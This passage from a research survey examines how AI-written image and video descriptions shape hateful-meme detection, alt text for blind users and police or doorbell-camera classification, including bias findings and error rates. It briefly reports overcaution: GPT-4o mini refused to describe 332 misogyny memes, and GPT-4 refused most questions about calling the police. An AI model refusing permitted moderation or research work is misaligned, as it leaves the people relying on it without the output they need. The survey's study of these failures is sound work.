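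Models that did fairly well on the Facebook memes did badly on FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues used the macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights both labels equally. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 68.3 on the Facebook memes and 46.0 on FBHM. GPT-5-mini fell from 73.6 to 50.2. A coin toss would score about 49 on FBHM, where two-thirds of the memes are hateful.

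The models did worst on a group of harmless memes that includes the counterspeech. Even with 32 labelled examples in the prompt, three versions of Qwen3-VL classified only 24 to 36 per cent of these memes correctly, flagging most as hateful. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the models gave more weight to hate-related words next to a protected group's name than to what the meme said about that group. Counterspeech and ironic praise caused false alarms in every model whose errors they analysed.

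The models also made the opposite error, missing hateful memes that were kindly worded. Some of these memes hid an attack behind false compassion, and others defended a group and then reversed the defense by adding that it was "opposite day". The invented example shows the same weakness, since the classifier missed the meme because of the calm sentence about women drivers.

But the models don't simply react to one forbidden word. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained small adjustments to Qwen3-VL's internal states, which raised its accuracy on the harmless group to between 66 and 70 per cent. They then took 50 memes that one adjusted version still wrongly flagged and covered parts of each meme, one at a time. The label stayed the same whichever part they covered in 31 cases, and it depended on the text alone in only 2.

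This counts against the simplest explanation, at least for the adjusted model. It doesn't show that the model understood the memes, because a meme can contain several alarming cues, and if someone covers one, the others may still be enough.

Most of the systems in this test read the meme without a generated interpretation. A good interpretation might help by stating outright that a meme mocks people who hate Muslims, but it might also add more alarming words. The one hint from this test is that U-CoT+, which has one model turn the meme into text before another judges it, scored only 48.4.

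Gligorić and colleagues measured the link between the two mistakes in plain text. They had GPT-4 judge whether statements used harmful language or only mentioned it, and it mistook 20 per cent of the mentions in replies to hate speech for use. In a separate task, GPT-4 judged whether replies to hate speech or misinformation were themselves harmful. It wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies on which it had confused mention with use, and 4.5 per cent of the others. Replies that are hard to understand could cause both errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that one causes the other. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the FBHM results suggest that newer models still have this problem with memes.

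Some developers use the prompt to help the model distinguish memes that express hateful views from memes that criticise them. The prompt in *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* (2026) includes an instruction not to mark a meme as hateful if it criticises hateful views. IntMeme's prompt has no such rule. It includes a question about what bias the meme conveys, but not about whether the meme supports or opposes that bias.

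### Correct labels with wrong reasons

Other memes besides the rainbow-flag one have received a correct label with a bad explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave 500 Facebook memes, half of them hateful, to four models from 2023 and 2024 and read the models' explanations for their labels.

GPT-4o mini and LLaVA each labelled a meme correctly but gave a wrong reason, an error that an accuracy score would not detect. GPT-4o mini labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but its explanation cited a harmless phrase from the meme's template and left out the phrase that carried the attack, "is this a shooting range". LLaVA labelled a misogynous meme correctly, but its explanation cited a phrase that doesn't appear on the meme.

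A harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" shows how such shortcuts can cause errors. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both labelled it hateful. LLaVA described the text as derogatory, and Claude described it as stereotypical and offensive, but Chowdhury and colleagues found no such content in it. If the meme had been hateful, the same shortcut would have produced a correct label.

Chowdhury and colleagues didn't count how often these things happened. Correct labels without a good reason were probably common, because LLaVA did little better than chance. When it labelled a meme hateful without seeing examples first, it was right 53 per cent of the time.

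These reasons also differ from IntMeme's interpretations in when they are written. The prompt that Chowdhury and colleagues print requires the model to give the label before the justification. Since models write in sequence, the written justification can't have influenced the label. IntMeme's classifier reads the interpretation before it classifies the meme, so any mistake in the interpretation becomes part of the evidence it uses.

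Systems that write an explanation before the label are not always more accurate. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, trained models to give a label either directly or after an explanation. On the Facebook memes, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 score of 71.9 when it answered directly and 62.3 when it explained first. A larger version scored 75.0 and 74.5.

Mei and colleagues then developed a training method that rewards explanations which lead to a confident and correct label. They measure confidence with the entropy of the decision,

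H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x),

where x is the meme with its prompt, e is the explanation, and the sum runs over the possible labels d. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of its label after writing the explanation, and 0.69 if it considers two labels equally likely. With the new method, the larger model's F1 score rose to 81.1, and its average entropy was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for a standard training method.

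Human raters found that the label followed from the explanation in every case they checked, but they rated the explanations only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness on average. An explanation can support the label and still be wrong about the meme. For example, the interpretation of the rainbow-flag meme would pass a consistency check because its warning about stigma fits the label "hateful".

Mei and colleagues also train their model to name the group under attack and the type of attack, so an answer that named disabled people instead of LGBT people would probably lose part of the reward. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) compares the model's explanation with one written by a person, which could expose the same mistake. Neither check shows whether a different explanation would have changed the label.

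### Changing only the description

Researchers could measure the effect of wording directly by giving a trained classifier several interpretations of each meme in a fixed set. The interpretations would report the same facts, but one would state the stereotype as true, another would attribute it to the meme, and a third would reject it. The share of labels that changed would show how much the framing matters, and comparing errors across groups would show which groups they affect most. No published test of this kind has been found for memes.

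IntMeme doesn't fill this gap, because Hee and Lee didn't measure how often a change of wording would reverse a label, or whether stereotyped interpretations cause more errors for some groups than for others. Their results do show that a meme's interpretation contains much of the information needed to classify it, and that adding interpretations improved the ranking of the Facebook memes. The LIME analysis shows that particular words in two interpretations influenced the score. Hee and Lee also warn that inaccurate interpretations could perpetuate stereotypes.

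The closest experiment is in *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024). LLaVA wrote two rationales for each meme, one for why it is harmless and one for why it is harmful, regardless of the correct label. A smaller model then read both rationales along with the meme and chose a label.

On the Facebook memes, this system was 75.6 per cent accurate with both rationales, 73.6 per cent with neither, 72.6 per cent with only the harmless one, and 70.6 per cent with only the harmful one. A single rationale was therefore worse than none on these memes, though this wasn't true of every collection tested.

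These figures don't show how many labels a one-sided rationale would reverse. Lin and colleagues seem to have trained a separate model for each condition, and a model trained only on arguments for harm can learn to discount them. Since they already have both rationales for each meme, they could instead train one model, give it the harmless and the harmful rationale in turn, and count the labels that change.

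Existing tests more often change the meme than the interpretation beside it. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), which introduced the Facebook collection, pairs hateful memes with harmless versions made by replacing either the picture or the words. *Text or Image?* (2024) used such pairs to test a classifier and found that adding captions and the names of celebrities to the text lowered its scores. Even a plain description can therefore make a classifier worse at distinguishing a hateful meme from its harmless counterpart. For text posts, *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) shows that adding an interpretation can change a model's label for the same post.

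Research on general questions about images also suggests that an interpretation could have a strong effect. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that vision-language models tend to follow the text when it contradicts the picture, and that open models do so more than commercial ones. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which a model combines the evidence from the text and the picture with its prior beliefs. A model that gives more weight to pictures can then still follow the text if the evidence in the text is strong enough.

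If the same holds for memes, an interpretation could determine the label even if the classifier has no special preference for text, because a sentence about stereotypes and discrimination seems to contain much more evidence of hatred than a photograph of a crowd with flags.

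## Descriptions that replace the image: whether to name race and gender

IntMeme gives its classifier the meme as well as the interpretation. Other systems give the classifier only a description, so their developers have to decide whether it should say "a Black woman", "a woman" or just "a person". Facebook removed gender words from the descriptions it generates for blind users, while researchers who build hateful-meme detectors have made an effort to include such words in theirs.

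### Facebook's list and the museums' rule

Blind people browse the web with screen readers, which read aloud the descriptions attached to images, called alt text. Facebook began generating alt text automatically in 2016. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) pieced together Facebook's policy from the company's research paper and website and from press reports. They didn't test the tool, so their account covers only the stated policy.

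Facebook had 30 people go through 200,000 random photos and pick the three to ten most prominent things in each. It took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103 of them. It cut all gender words because it considered gender too personal and culture-dependent for a photo to show. It also cut "young" and "happy" as too vague, but kept "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry".

The tool also had a confidence threshold of about 80 per cent for using a word, rising to as much as 98 per cent for sensitive words. A Facebook representative told reporters that race would need a threshold much higher than 80 per cent. In January 2021 the company expanded the list to 1,200 concepts but did not say whether its policy on race or gender had changed.

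Facebook's main worry was that a blind user can't see that a tag is wrong. Someone might repeat an insulting error in a comment on a friend's photo, and the company had in mind the Google software that tagged Black people as gorillas. But caution made the descriptions very bare. An artist ran the tool on the photograph of President Kennedy's car moments before the assassination, and got "Ten people, car". (Technical limits explain part of this.)

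Hanley and colleagues compare this with two museums, the Cooper Hewitt in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago, whose staff write alt text by hand. The Cooper Hewitt holds that blind visitors should be told whatever sighted visitors can see. Both museums recommend describing skin tone, and naming ethnicity only where the writer knows it. Both default to "person", but the Cooper Hewitt allows a gender word where gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", and its own examples use gender words throughout. Museums have few enough images that staff can look these details up. The Chicago museum has about 2,500 works, while Facebook users were uploading 350 million images a day.

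A confidence threshold implies a judgement about costs. Suppose a correct label is worth V to the reader, a wrong one costs C, and leaving the label out counts as zero. If the label is correct with probability p, including it pays when

pV > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(V + C).

A threshold of 0.8 therefore makes sense if a wrong label does four times as much harm as a correct label does good. A threshold of 0.98 makes sense if the harm is 49 times the good. This assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy and that a correct label is always useful.

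The second assumption often fails. Hanley and colleagues separate three questions: whether a model can recognise something, whether the category has clear visible boundaries, and whether it matters in this picture. A wheelchair is easy to recognise and define, but mentioning it can still draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with the photo, and a confidence threshold can't determine whether the wheelchair is relevant.

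### What blind readers ask for

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Participants wanted to know what others looked like much more often than they described themselves. Of the 22 who regularly posted photos, 21 wrote descriptions for them, but only three regularly included their race, gender and disabilities. Most assumed their friends already knew these details.

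Nineteen wanted this information when a conversation was about identity. One man was arguing online with an activist when she accused him of talking to her the way men typically talk to women. He hadn't known she was a woman. Others wanted it to find Black-owned businesses, or to judge whether a hair product suited hair like theirs.

When the describer can't ask the person in the photo, 24 of the 25 participants preferred descriptions of visible features, such as skin tone, hairstyle and clothes, over identity labels. But one participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Two others thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should say so.

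The participants split on whether AI should describe race, gender and disability at all. Six wanted such descriptions released despite the errors, nine wanted developers to wait, and ten doubted that AI was suited to the task. Microsoft's app Seeing AI had described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Bennett and colleagues recruited people whom describers often get wrong, so these 25 participants are not a cross-section of blind users. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people often asked for gender across websites, while details such as hair colour mattered on dating sites.

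Readers can still guess a person's identity from a description that mentions only appearance. Hanley and colleagues point out that if a description contains only "person" and "red nail polish", readers give the nail polish more weight than they would if they could see the photo. Classifiers similarly infer gender from captions with the gender words masked.

But blind users, unlike a text-only classifier, can decide when to rely on a description and can check it in other ways. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind participants described relying on these tools mostly when the stakes were low or they already had an idea of the right answer. To check an answer, they felt the object, asked a sighted person or tried another app.

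### What the tools write now

Microsoft's current captioning service uses gender words by default. Developers can turn on a setting that replaces "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" with "person". The example caption in the documentation is "a man pointing at a screen", with a confidence of 0.49.

Microsoft's *Overview* of alt text recommends a threshold of 0.4 for an older version of the service. This is far lower than Facebook's 80 per cent, but the two aren't directly comparable because Microsoft's figure applies to a whole caption. The *Overview* also warns of embarrassing errors, such as calling an adult woman a "girl", and suggests the newer version with the neutral setting as a partial remedy.

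The neutral setting can replace a gendered noun but leave a gendered pronoun. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user named mm reported the caption "a person with her eyes closed".

Microsoft has also treated blind users as a special case. In 2022 it announced that it would remove gender and age guesses from its general face-analysis service, but it kept them for Seeing AI, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Facebook, by contrast, had withheld gender from blind users, partly because they couldn't check it.

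Be My Eyes, a company whose app describes photos for blind people, is more cautious about faces. According to its page *Using Be My AI*, the app describes pictures with faces but can't identify people or give detailed information about them. In Illinois, it doesn't describe faces at all, for legal reasons. The page doesn't specify whether gender or skin tone counts as detailed information. An earlier company post, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, contrasted privacy and regulation with users' wish to know about the world around them, "including faces".

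### Set questions about the target

A meme detector needs information about who is under attack. PromptHate, an older system, replaced a meme's picture with a plain caption, which often left this information out. *Pro-Cap* (2023) tried to supply it by putting a fixed list of questions to BLIP-2, a vision-language model that was given no further training.

One question is about the general content of the picture. Five are about a person's race, gender, religion, country and any disability, and another is about the animal shown, because some memes use pigs to insult Muslims. Two more check whether the picture contains a person or an animal. If the model finds no person, the system drops the answers about people. It joins the remaining answers to the words on the meme and passes everything to a text-only classifier.

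On the Facebook memes, this raised PromptHate's accuracy from 67.8 to 72.3 per cent. Accuracy was 70.1 per cent with only the general content question, so the questions about targets added about 2 points, or 11 of the 500 test memes. They added about 3 points on COVID-19 memes and almost nothing on memes about women, perhaps because an ordinary caption already mentions that the person is a woman.

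The developers also tried one target or animal question at a time. The table shows the results on the Facebook memes.

| Question | AUC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| Disability | 85.3 | 76.0 |
| Animal | 84.9 | 75.5 |
| Religion | 84.9 | 75.5 |
| Gender | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| Race | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| All questions | 83.6 | 75.1 |

A single well-chosen question did better than the whole list. The developers suggest that irrelevant answers interfere with classification, since knowing a person's religion doesn't help with a meme that attacks Black people.

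That may be right, but the animal question, which isn't about people, also beat the full list. Every version in the comparison also received separate tags with demographic information and the names of things in the picture, so the classifier had other information about race and gender whichever question was used. The differences in accuracy are about as large as those between training runs, and the full list had the highest accuracy on the COVID-19 memes. The result is a good reason to ask fewer questions, but it doesn't show which fact about a person a classifier needs.

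### Guessing a religion from a photograph

A picture rarely shows a person's religion or which country they come from. To answer a question such as "What is the religion of the person in the image?", BLIP-2 therefore has to rely on skin, clothes and setting. Van Miltenburg found this kind of unwarranted inference in human captions.

In the published answers, BLIP-2 gave Switzerland as the country and "santa claus" as the religion for a woman in a bikini and a Santa hat. For a photo of a Black man and a white woman, it gave Afghanistan and Christianity. It described another picture as a black cat on a tiled floor when asked about content, and as a Muslim in a black T-shirt when asked about religion. The classifier correctly labelled that meme hateful, and the developers present the result as a success because the answers supplied words such as "muslim".

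A wrong guess can still be useful evidence about a meme, because the meme's maker may expect viewers to make the same guess. If a meme presents a man as a Muslim to mock Muslims, his actual religion doesn't affect whether the meme is hateful. But Pro-Cap's text states the guess as a fact about the man.

One harmless meme shows a bearded man laughing in the woods, with text that calls Islam a religion of peace and asks people to stop criticising it. BLIP-2's answers gave his country as Egypt and described him as "a muslim man with a beard". The classifier labelled the meme hateful. The developers suspect that it learned from hateful memes about Muslims to treat any mention of Muslims as a sign of hate. The meme's text also mentions Islam, so BLIP-2's guesses about the man may not have caused the error by themselves.

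### U-CoT+, step by step

*Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025; presented at the 2026 Web Conference) introduces U-CoT+, a newer system built on the same idea. It uses small open models and needs no training on labelled memes.

1. A vision-language model, LLaVA or Qwen2-VL, writes a general description of the meme and reports whether it shows any people.
2. If it does, the same model answers separate questions about their gender, "perceived" race, disability, distinctive appearance and whether any of them is a celebrity.
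3. A text-only language model merges the answers into a single description.
4. The text-only model reads that description and written guidelines, reasons step by step, and labels the meme harmful or harmless.

Pan and colleagues write the third step as

D_h = LLM(D_l, I_r, I_g, I_d, I_a, I_c),

where D_l is the general description, the five I terms are the answers on race, gender, disability, appearance and celebrity, and D_h is the merged text. The final step never uses the image.

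The questions change with the collection. Those for memes about women include whether a woman looks overweight, and those for political memes include whether anyone of Middle Eastern descent appears. U-CoT+ doesn't ask the vision-language model for a person's religion or nationality, but on the Facebook memes the text model has to choose which protected groups are involved from a list that includes Muslims. It then lists common stereotypes about those groups and uses them to judge the meme. If the vision-language model gets someone's race wrong, the text model may look for the wrong stereotypes.

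The guidelines tell the model not to assume that a meme is meant as a joke and to treat a caption that neutrally describes the picture as innocent. For memes about LGBTQ+ pride, they include a question that IntMeme's prompt lacks: whether the meme supports or opposes the community.

### Where the accuracy comes from

U-CoT+ classified 72.9 per cent of the Facebook memes correctly. GPT-4o mini scored 67.6 when it classified the memes directly, Pro-Cap with its extra tags scored 75.1, and the best system trained on labelled memes scored 82.1. On Harm-P, a collection about US politics, U-CoT+ scored 65.4, while trained systems exceeded 90.

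Pan and colleagues took the system apart to see what helped. The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-14B as the text-only model.

| Memes | Vision-language model judges the meme | Text model judges the description | Text model with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 64.2 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 56.3 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ pride) | 60.2 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 66.4 | 59.6 | 83.6 |

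Replacing the meme with a description appears to help on three of the four collections, but some of the gain may come from the text model's size, since it has twice as many parameters as the vision-language model. With a 7-billion-parameter text model, accuracy on the Facebook memes without guidelines was 66.7, and with Llama 3.1 8B it was 63.5, slightly worse than the vision-language model alone. For PrideMM, the table shows results for LLaVA, the weaker of the two describers at judging memes. The other, Qwen2-VL, scored 68.4 when given the memes directly.

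The 24-point jump on HarMeme comes from the guidelines. Pan and colleagues found that HarMeme's labellers tended to mark memes that damaged Donald Trump's image as harmful, and the guidelines list typical attacks on Trump and Joe Biden. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from telling the model how these labellers judged harm.

Using a stronger vision model, GPT-4o mini, to write the descriptions made little difference to accuracy, which rose by half a point on the Facebook memes and fell by 3 points on PrideMM. GPT-4o mini also refused to process 332 memes from MAMI, the misogyny collection, so Pan and colleagues used their own descriptions for those. A moderation system that relied on a model with such guardrails would have no description for many of the memes that most need checking.

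Pan and colleagues then read the reasoning behind a sample of wrong labels. In one case, the vision-language model failed to recognise Anne Frank, so the text model missed a cruel joke about ash. In another, the labellers had marked a meme as an attack on Joe Biden, but the model took the LGBTQ+ community to be the target and labelled the meme harmless. Other errors came from applying the guidelines too strictly, for example to sarcasm about a political debate, and from attacks the guidelines didn't cover, such as one on vegans. They chose equal numbers of false alarms and misses, so the sample can't show which is more common.

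### Whether "a person" hides the target

Pan and colleagues justify the separate questions by arguing that developers train newer models to avoid bias, so the models write "a person" or "some people" and omit details that a meme detector needs.

U-CoT+ cites earlier work for the claim that models avoid naming race and gender, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Other studies support the claim only in part. In Marin-Llobet and colleagues' test, three of the four models avoided naming a gender, but the people in the pictures had been made to look ambiguous. LLaVA, one of the two models U-CoT+ uses to describe images, often named a gender anyway. The VisBias results suggest that some descriptions omit race only for white people. Microsoft's service writes "man" and "woman" unless a developer turns that off.

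The second half of the claim, that the missing words affect the label, is plausible. A detector given "some people at a bus stop" and a line about pest control has little evidence that the meme attacks immigrants. But the published ablations don't test this directly by giving the text model the general description alone, with the same guidelines, and counting how many labels change. Pro-Cap's small gain of 2 points on the Facebook memes is closer to a direct measurement.

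Naming the group in the description isn't enough for a correct label either. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the text model had an accurate description of a meme about a Middle Eastern person and a plane, but without guidelines it interpreted the joke as being about wealthy people who own planes. When it was given guidelines, it identified an allusion to the September 11 attacks and labelled the meme harmful.

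### Leaving the group out or getting it wrong

In moderation, both naming a group and leaving it out can harm the people in that group. If a description omits that a meme's target is Muslim, the classifier may miss an attack on Muslims. But a classifier that has learned to link the word "Muslim" with hate may remove a Muslim's harmless post when the description includes it. A wrong guess about the person's identity can also misdirect the search for stereotypes.

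The case for naming the group is stronger for memes than for ordinary alt text, because some memes make no sense without it. That doesn't justify presenting a guess as a fact. "The meme presents the man as a Muslim" would give a classifier the same information about the target as "a Muslim man", without claiming to know his religion. Pan and colleagues partly address this by asking for "perceived" race, but their published merging prompts contain no instruction to keep that word.

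A platform could use separate descriptions, giving blind users words about appearance and keeping the answers about race and gender inside its moderation system. It could also ask about race and gender only when the words on a meme refer to a group. This rule would exclude most ordinary photos, but it would miss the pest-control meme, whose words don't mention anyone.

Choosing between these options would require error rates for each perceived group, but Pan and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1 for whole collections, not errors by group. Their system already records a perceived race and gender for the people in each meme, so they could count false alarms and misses separately for each group, checking the model's guesses against human labels for a sample. They acknowledge that biases in the language models could make moderation unfair, and advise human moderators to treat the verdicts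 with caution. But a moderator who checks only the written reasoning will see the same guess about the person that the model was given.

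## Security and police video: from what the camera shows to whether someone is a threat

Cameras record far more video than anyone can watch. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a year-long trial in London in which 814 police officers made 48,281 body-camera recordings, totaling more than 12,000 hours. Home camera owners have the same problem on a smaller scale, and they soon ignore a device that sends an alert for every passing car. A model can turn the footage into short texts, and a second program can then sort those texts under labels such as "theft", "assault on officers" or "notify the owner".

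*Towards Surveillance Video-and-Language Understanding* (2023) added generated captions to the visual data that programs use to spot unusual events, and the programs became more accurate. In a 2025 evaluation by Benschop and colleagues, described in *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote descriptions of surveillance video and another scored them for labels such as "theft". The system did well on clear events, such as a fight in the middle of the picture, and worse on noisy or partly hidden ones. The main evidence about bias comes from an older, simpler test that used a single model.

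### Whether to call the police

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used clips from Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. From about 519,000 clips that Ring owners had shared on the Neighbors app, the researchers chose 928 from 2019, recorded in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each lasts less than a minute and shows one person.

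Online workers labelled the activity, the time of day, and the person's gender and skin tone. They rated skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which Zhao and colleagues had used for COCO. Two workers labelled each clip, and a third settled disagreements. By these labels, 365 clips (39 per cent) show a theft or break-in, including attempted ones. In the others, someone waits at the door, leaves or talks to a resident. The person has darker skin in 268 clips. Random sampling had produced few of these, so the researchers searched more footage for them. The researchers used census data for each area's share of white residents, age, home ownership, income and house prices.

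GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet received up to ten frames from each clip and were asked either whether a crime was happening or whether the police should be called. The prompt described the person as "unfamiliar", which may itself encourage suspicion. The models had to answer yes or no and then give a reason. With three runs per clip, each model produced 2,784 responses to each question.

The models rarely reported a crime. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did ten times, and Claude did in 12 per cent of its responses. They recommended calling the police far more often, as the table shows. The percentages for GPT-4 exclude its refusals, which made up 81 per cent of its responses to this question.

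| Model | Usable responses | "Yes", crime in clip | "Yes", no crime in clip | "Yes", majority-white areas | "Yes", other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 538 | 38.9% | 11.9% | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini | 2,784 | 57.9% | 38.5% | 46.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude | 2,784 | 46.6% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 45.2% |

Claude's recommendation hardly depended on whether a crime was taking place. All three models are now several generations old, so these rates are historical, but how the disparities appeared is still instructive.

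### Neighbourhood and skin tone

The areas differ in more than race, and so do the clips. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression for each model:

Pr(yes) = β₀ + β₁(activity) + β₂(night) + β₃(darker skin) + β₄(man) + β₅(share of white residents) + …

The dots stand for the other census figures. Each coefficient β estimates how much the chance of a "yes" changes with one factor while the rest stay the same. The margins of error treat the three runs for a clip as related, so three near-identical answers don't count as three separate clips. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

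| Factor | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of white residents | −0.313* | −0.156* | −0.093 |
| Darker skin | −0.014 | −0.059* | 0.035 |
| Night | 0.475* | 0.372* | 0.332* |

Assuming the share of white residents is coded from 0 to 1, GPT-4 is about 19 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in an area that is 80 per cent white than in one that is 20 per cent white. Gemini is about 9 points less likely. Claude is also less likely to recommend it, but that difference could be due to chance.

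This disparity depends on what the regression adjusts for. In the unadjusted figures, Gemini recommended the police about equally often in both kinds of area. When the regression adjusts only for whether the clip shows a crime, the difference between areas isn't significant for any of the models. Race, income and house prices tend to vary together, and a straight-line formula may not separate their effects well. Camera owners in different areas may also share clips that differ in ways the six activity labels don't capture.

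For clips that do show a crime, Gemini showed the opposite pattern, recommending the police for 64.7 per cent of those in majority-white areas and 51.8 per cent of those elsewhere. This is also a disparity, because crime victims in the other areas would get fewer alerts. For clips without a crime, no model's recommendations differed significantly between the two kinds of area.

Darker skin did not make any model significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. Gemini was slightly less likely to do so, but it also gave more ambiguous answers about darker-skinned people, so the difference may not mean it was more lenient. The margins of error include increases of up to about 8 points for GPT-4 and 10 for Claude. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the work, the researchers suggest that skin tone mattered little because the field had focused on that bias. Calacci adds that a company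 would probably test for skin-tone bias before release but miss bias linked to neighbourhoods.

The models had no information about the neighbourhood except what the frames showed, usually a few yards in front of a door. Jain and colleagues compared how often phrases of three to five words appeared in the reasons the models gave for clips from each kind of area. GPT-4 disproportionately used "high visibility vest" and "appears to be delivery" in majority-white areas. In the other areas, Gemini disproportionately used "casing the property" and "which could contain burglary tools", and Claude disproportionately used "individual lurking near someone".

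These lists suggest a pattern, but it is less consistent than in those examples, since Gemini's list for majority-white areas includes "house for burglary". The comparison also doesn't adjust for what people in the clips were doing, and delivery workers in vests may have appeared more often in some areas. Matched images of people would remove that doubt, but nobody has made an equivalent set for streets and front doors.

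### One model for the words and the verdict

The experiment can't show that phrases such as "casing the property" led to the recommendation to call the police. The same model processed the frames, gave the verdict and wrote the reason, and the prompt required the verdict first. There was no second classifier that read the words.

One clip shows how much the question can change the description. The workers had labelled the person as waiting at the door for a reply. When asked about a crime, GPT-4 answered no and described a person "checking or reading some papers". When asked about the police, it answered yes and described the same person as "suspiciously lingering around the entrance" with what looked like someone else's mail. A classifier that received only the second description would have much more reason to raise an alarm than one that received only the first.

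Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested the step that Jain and colleagues left out, although their text came from invented emergency calls instead of a camera. Eleven language models read a call and assigned one of five priorities, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each of 15 scenarios had two versions. In the five on race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. For these, the measure of bias is

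Δ = (mean priority with the racial label) − (mean priority without it),

so a positive value means that the label made the call more urgent. The other scenarios varied gender or signs that someone was Muslim, such as a hijab.

Bias appeared mainly when it was unclear how serious the incident was, and largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. Signs of religion had the largest effect, followed by gender and then race. In several scenarios, the bias went against the expected stereotype. The label influenced the models even though they were explicitly told to judge only the incident.

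The study used only five scenarios per category, and the 30 repetitions of each were the same call with different opening and closing phrases. But its finding about unclear incidents matters for cameras, because "A man stands at the door" is much closer to an ambiguous call than to a report of a stabbing, so an added label can affect the result more.

### Police video that one model describes and another sorts

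In November 2026, Mustafa and Husain published a test of a real two-model chain. They used 118 minutes of body-camera footage, made up of 27 recordings from 16 UK police forces that police or news outlets had already made public. The recordings over-represent severe and well-known incidents. No police force has used the system. It works in three steps.

1. A model divides the recording into chapters.
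2. NarrativeBridge, a video-captioning model, writes free-text descriptions of events from the frames, with start and end times. PAL, an audio model, transcribes the speech.
3. GPT-5 reads both texts, without the video or the sound. It assigns each event one of 16 types, such as "assault on officers" or "handcuffing and physical restraint", or marks it as unmapped. It also assigns roles, for example that an officer restrained a member of the public.

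GPT-5 can't add, remove, merge or retime events, so it can't add a punch that didn't happen. But if NarrativeBridge describes one, GPT-5 can't remove it and can at most leave the event without a type.

GPT-5's prompt also prohibits inferring guilt or intent. NarrativeBridge takes no prompt, and its developers designed it to describe why events happen as well as what happens. It could therefore introduce an unfounded motive into the first text, and GPT-5 couldn't check it because it doesn't see the footage. Mustafa and Husain don't report whether this happened.

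Their central measure is the unsupported-event rate,

U = (events that the recording does not support) / (all events in the output).

They compared the hybrid pipeline with three models that take video and sound together. GPT-5 sorted the output of all of them. The table also gives the F1 score for events, because a system could lower U just by reporting very little.

| System | Unsupported events (%) | Misattributed utterances (%) | Event F1 |
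|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid pipeline | 13.6 | 27.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2 | 30.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7 | 36.2 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5 | 47.6 | 49.7 |

The hybrid pipeline got most of the words right, with a word error rate of 5.7 per cent, but it failed to identify the correct kind of speaker (officer, member of the public or other) for more than a quarter of the utterances. That figure includes utterances for which it produced nothing. In a police record, a wrong speaker label could attribute someone else's threat to a suspect.

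"Unsupported" events include pure inventions, duplicates, events with one wrong detail and cases too unclear to decide. Another AI model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, watched the footage and judged which events were unsupported. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample events. Only 25 of those were unsupported, so its error rate on unsupported events, which matter most, is uncertain.

The 13.6 per cent also can't be divided between NarrativeBridge and GPT-5. NarrativeBridge may have described something that didn't happen, or GPT-5 may have given the wrong role to someone in a real event. A version without GPT-5 would help to separate these errors, but Mustafa and Husain didn't test one.

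The results also can't be used to compare racial groups, because the annotation rules prohibited labels for perceived race, ethnicity, gender and age, partly to protect privacy. Without those labels, nobody can calculate whether the pipeline attributes unsupported aggression to Black people more often than to white people. Mustafa and Husain warn that the absence of a disparity in their results "is not evidence of none". Even with labels, a comparison based on only 27 recordings would have been very uncertain.

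In two of the recordings, the person officers restrain turns out to be the victim. If a text calls this person "the suspect" early on, a model that can't see the footage could assign them the wrong role.

Merging several texts can also make a claim sound more certain. In *BodyCam-VQA*, a model summarises body-camera footage and answers follow-up questions about it, and a language model then combines everything into one caption. Gupta and colleagues, some of whom work for the body-camera maker Axon, applied this to 359 one-minute clips from Chicago's police oversight office. In their published example, sounds and brief glimpses "imply" the presence of several officers in one answer, but voices and visual cues "confirm" it in the final caption. The caption also calls a 20-second struggle "intense", a word absent from the printed summary and answers. Neither change does much harm here, but restating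 "appears to reach for something" with more certainty could affect a judgement about force.

### Written descriptions in home cameras

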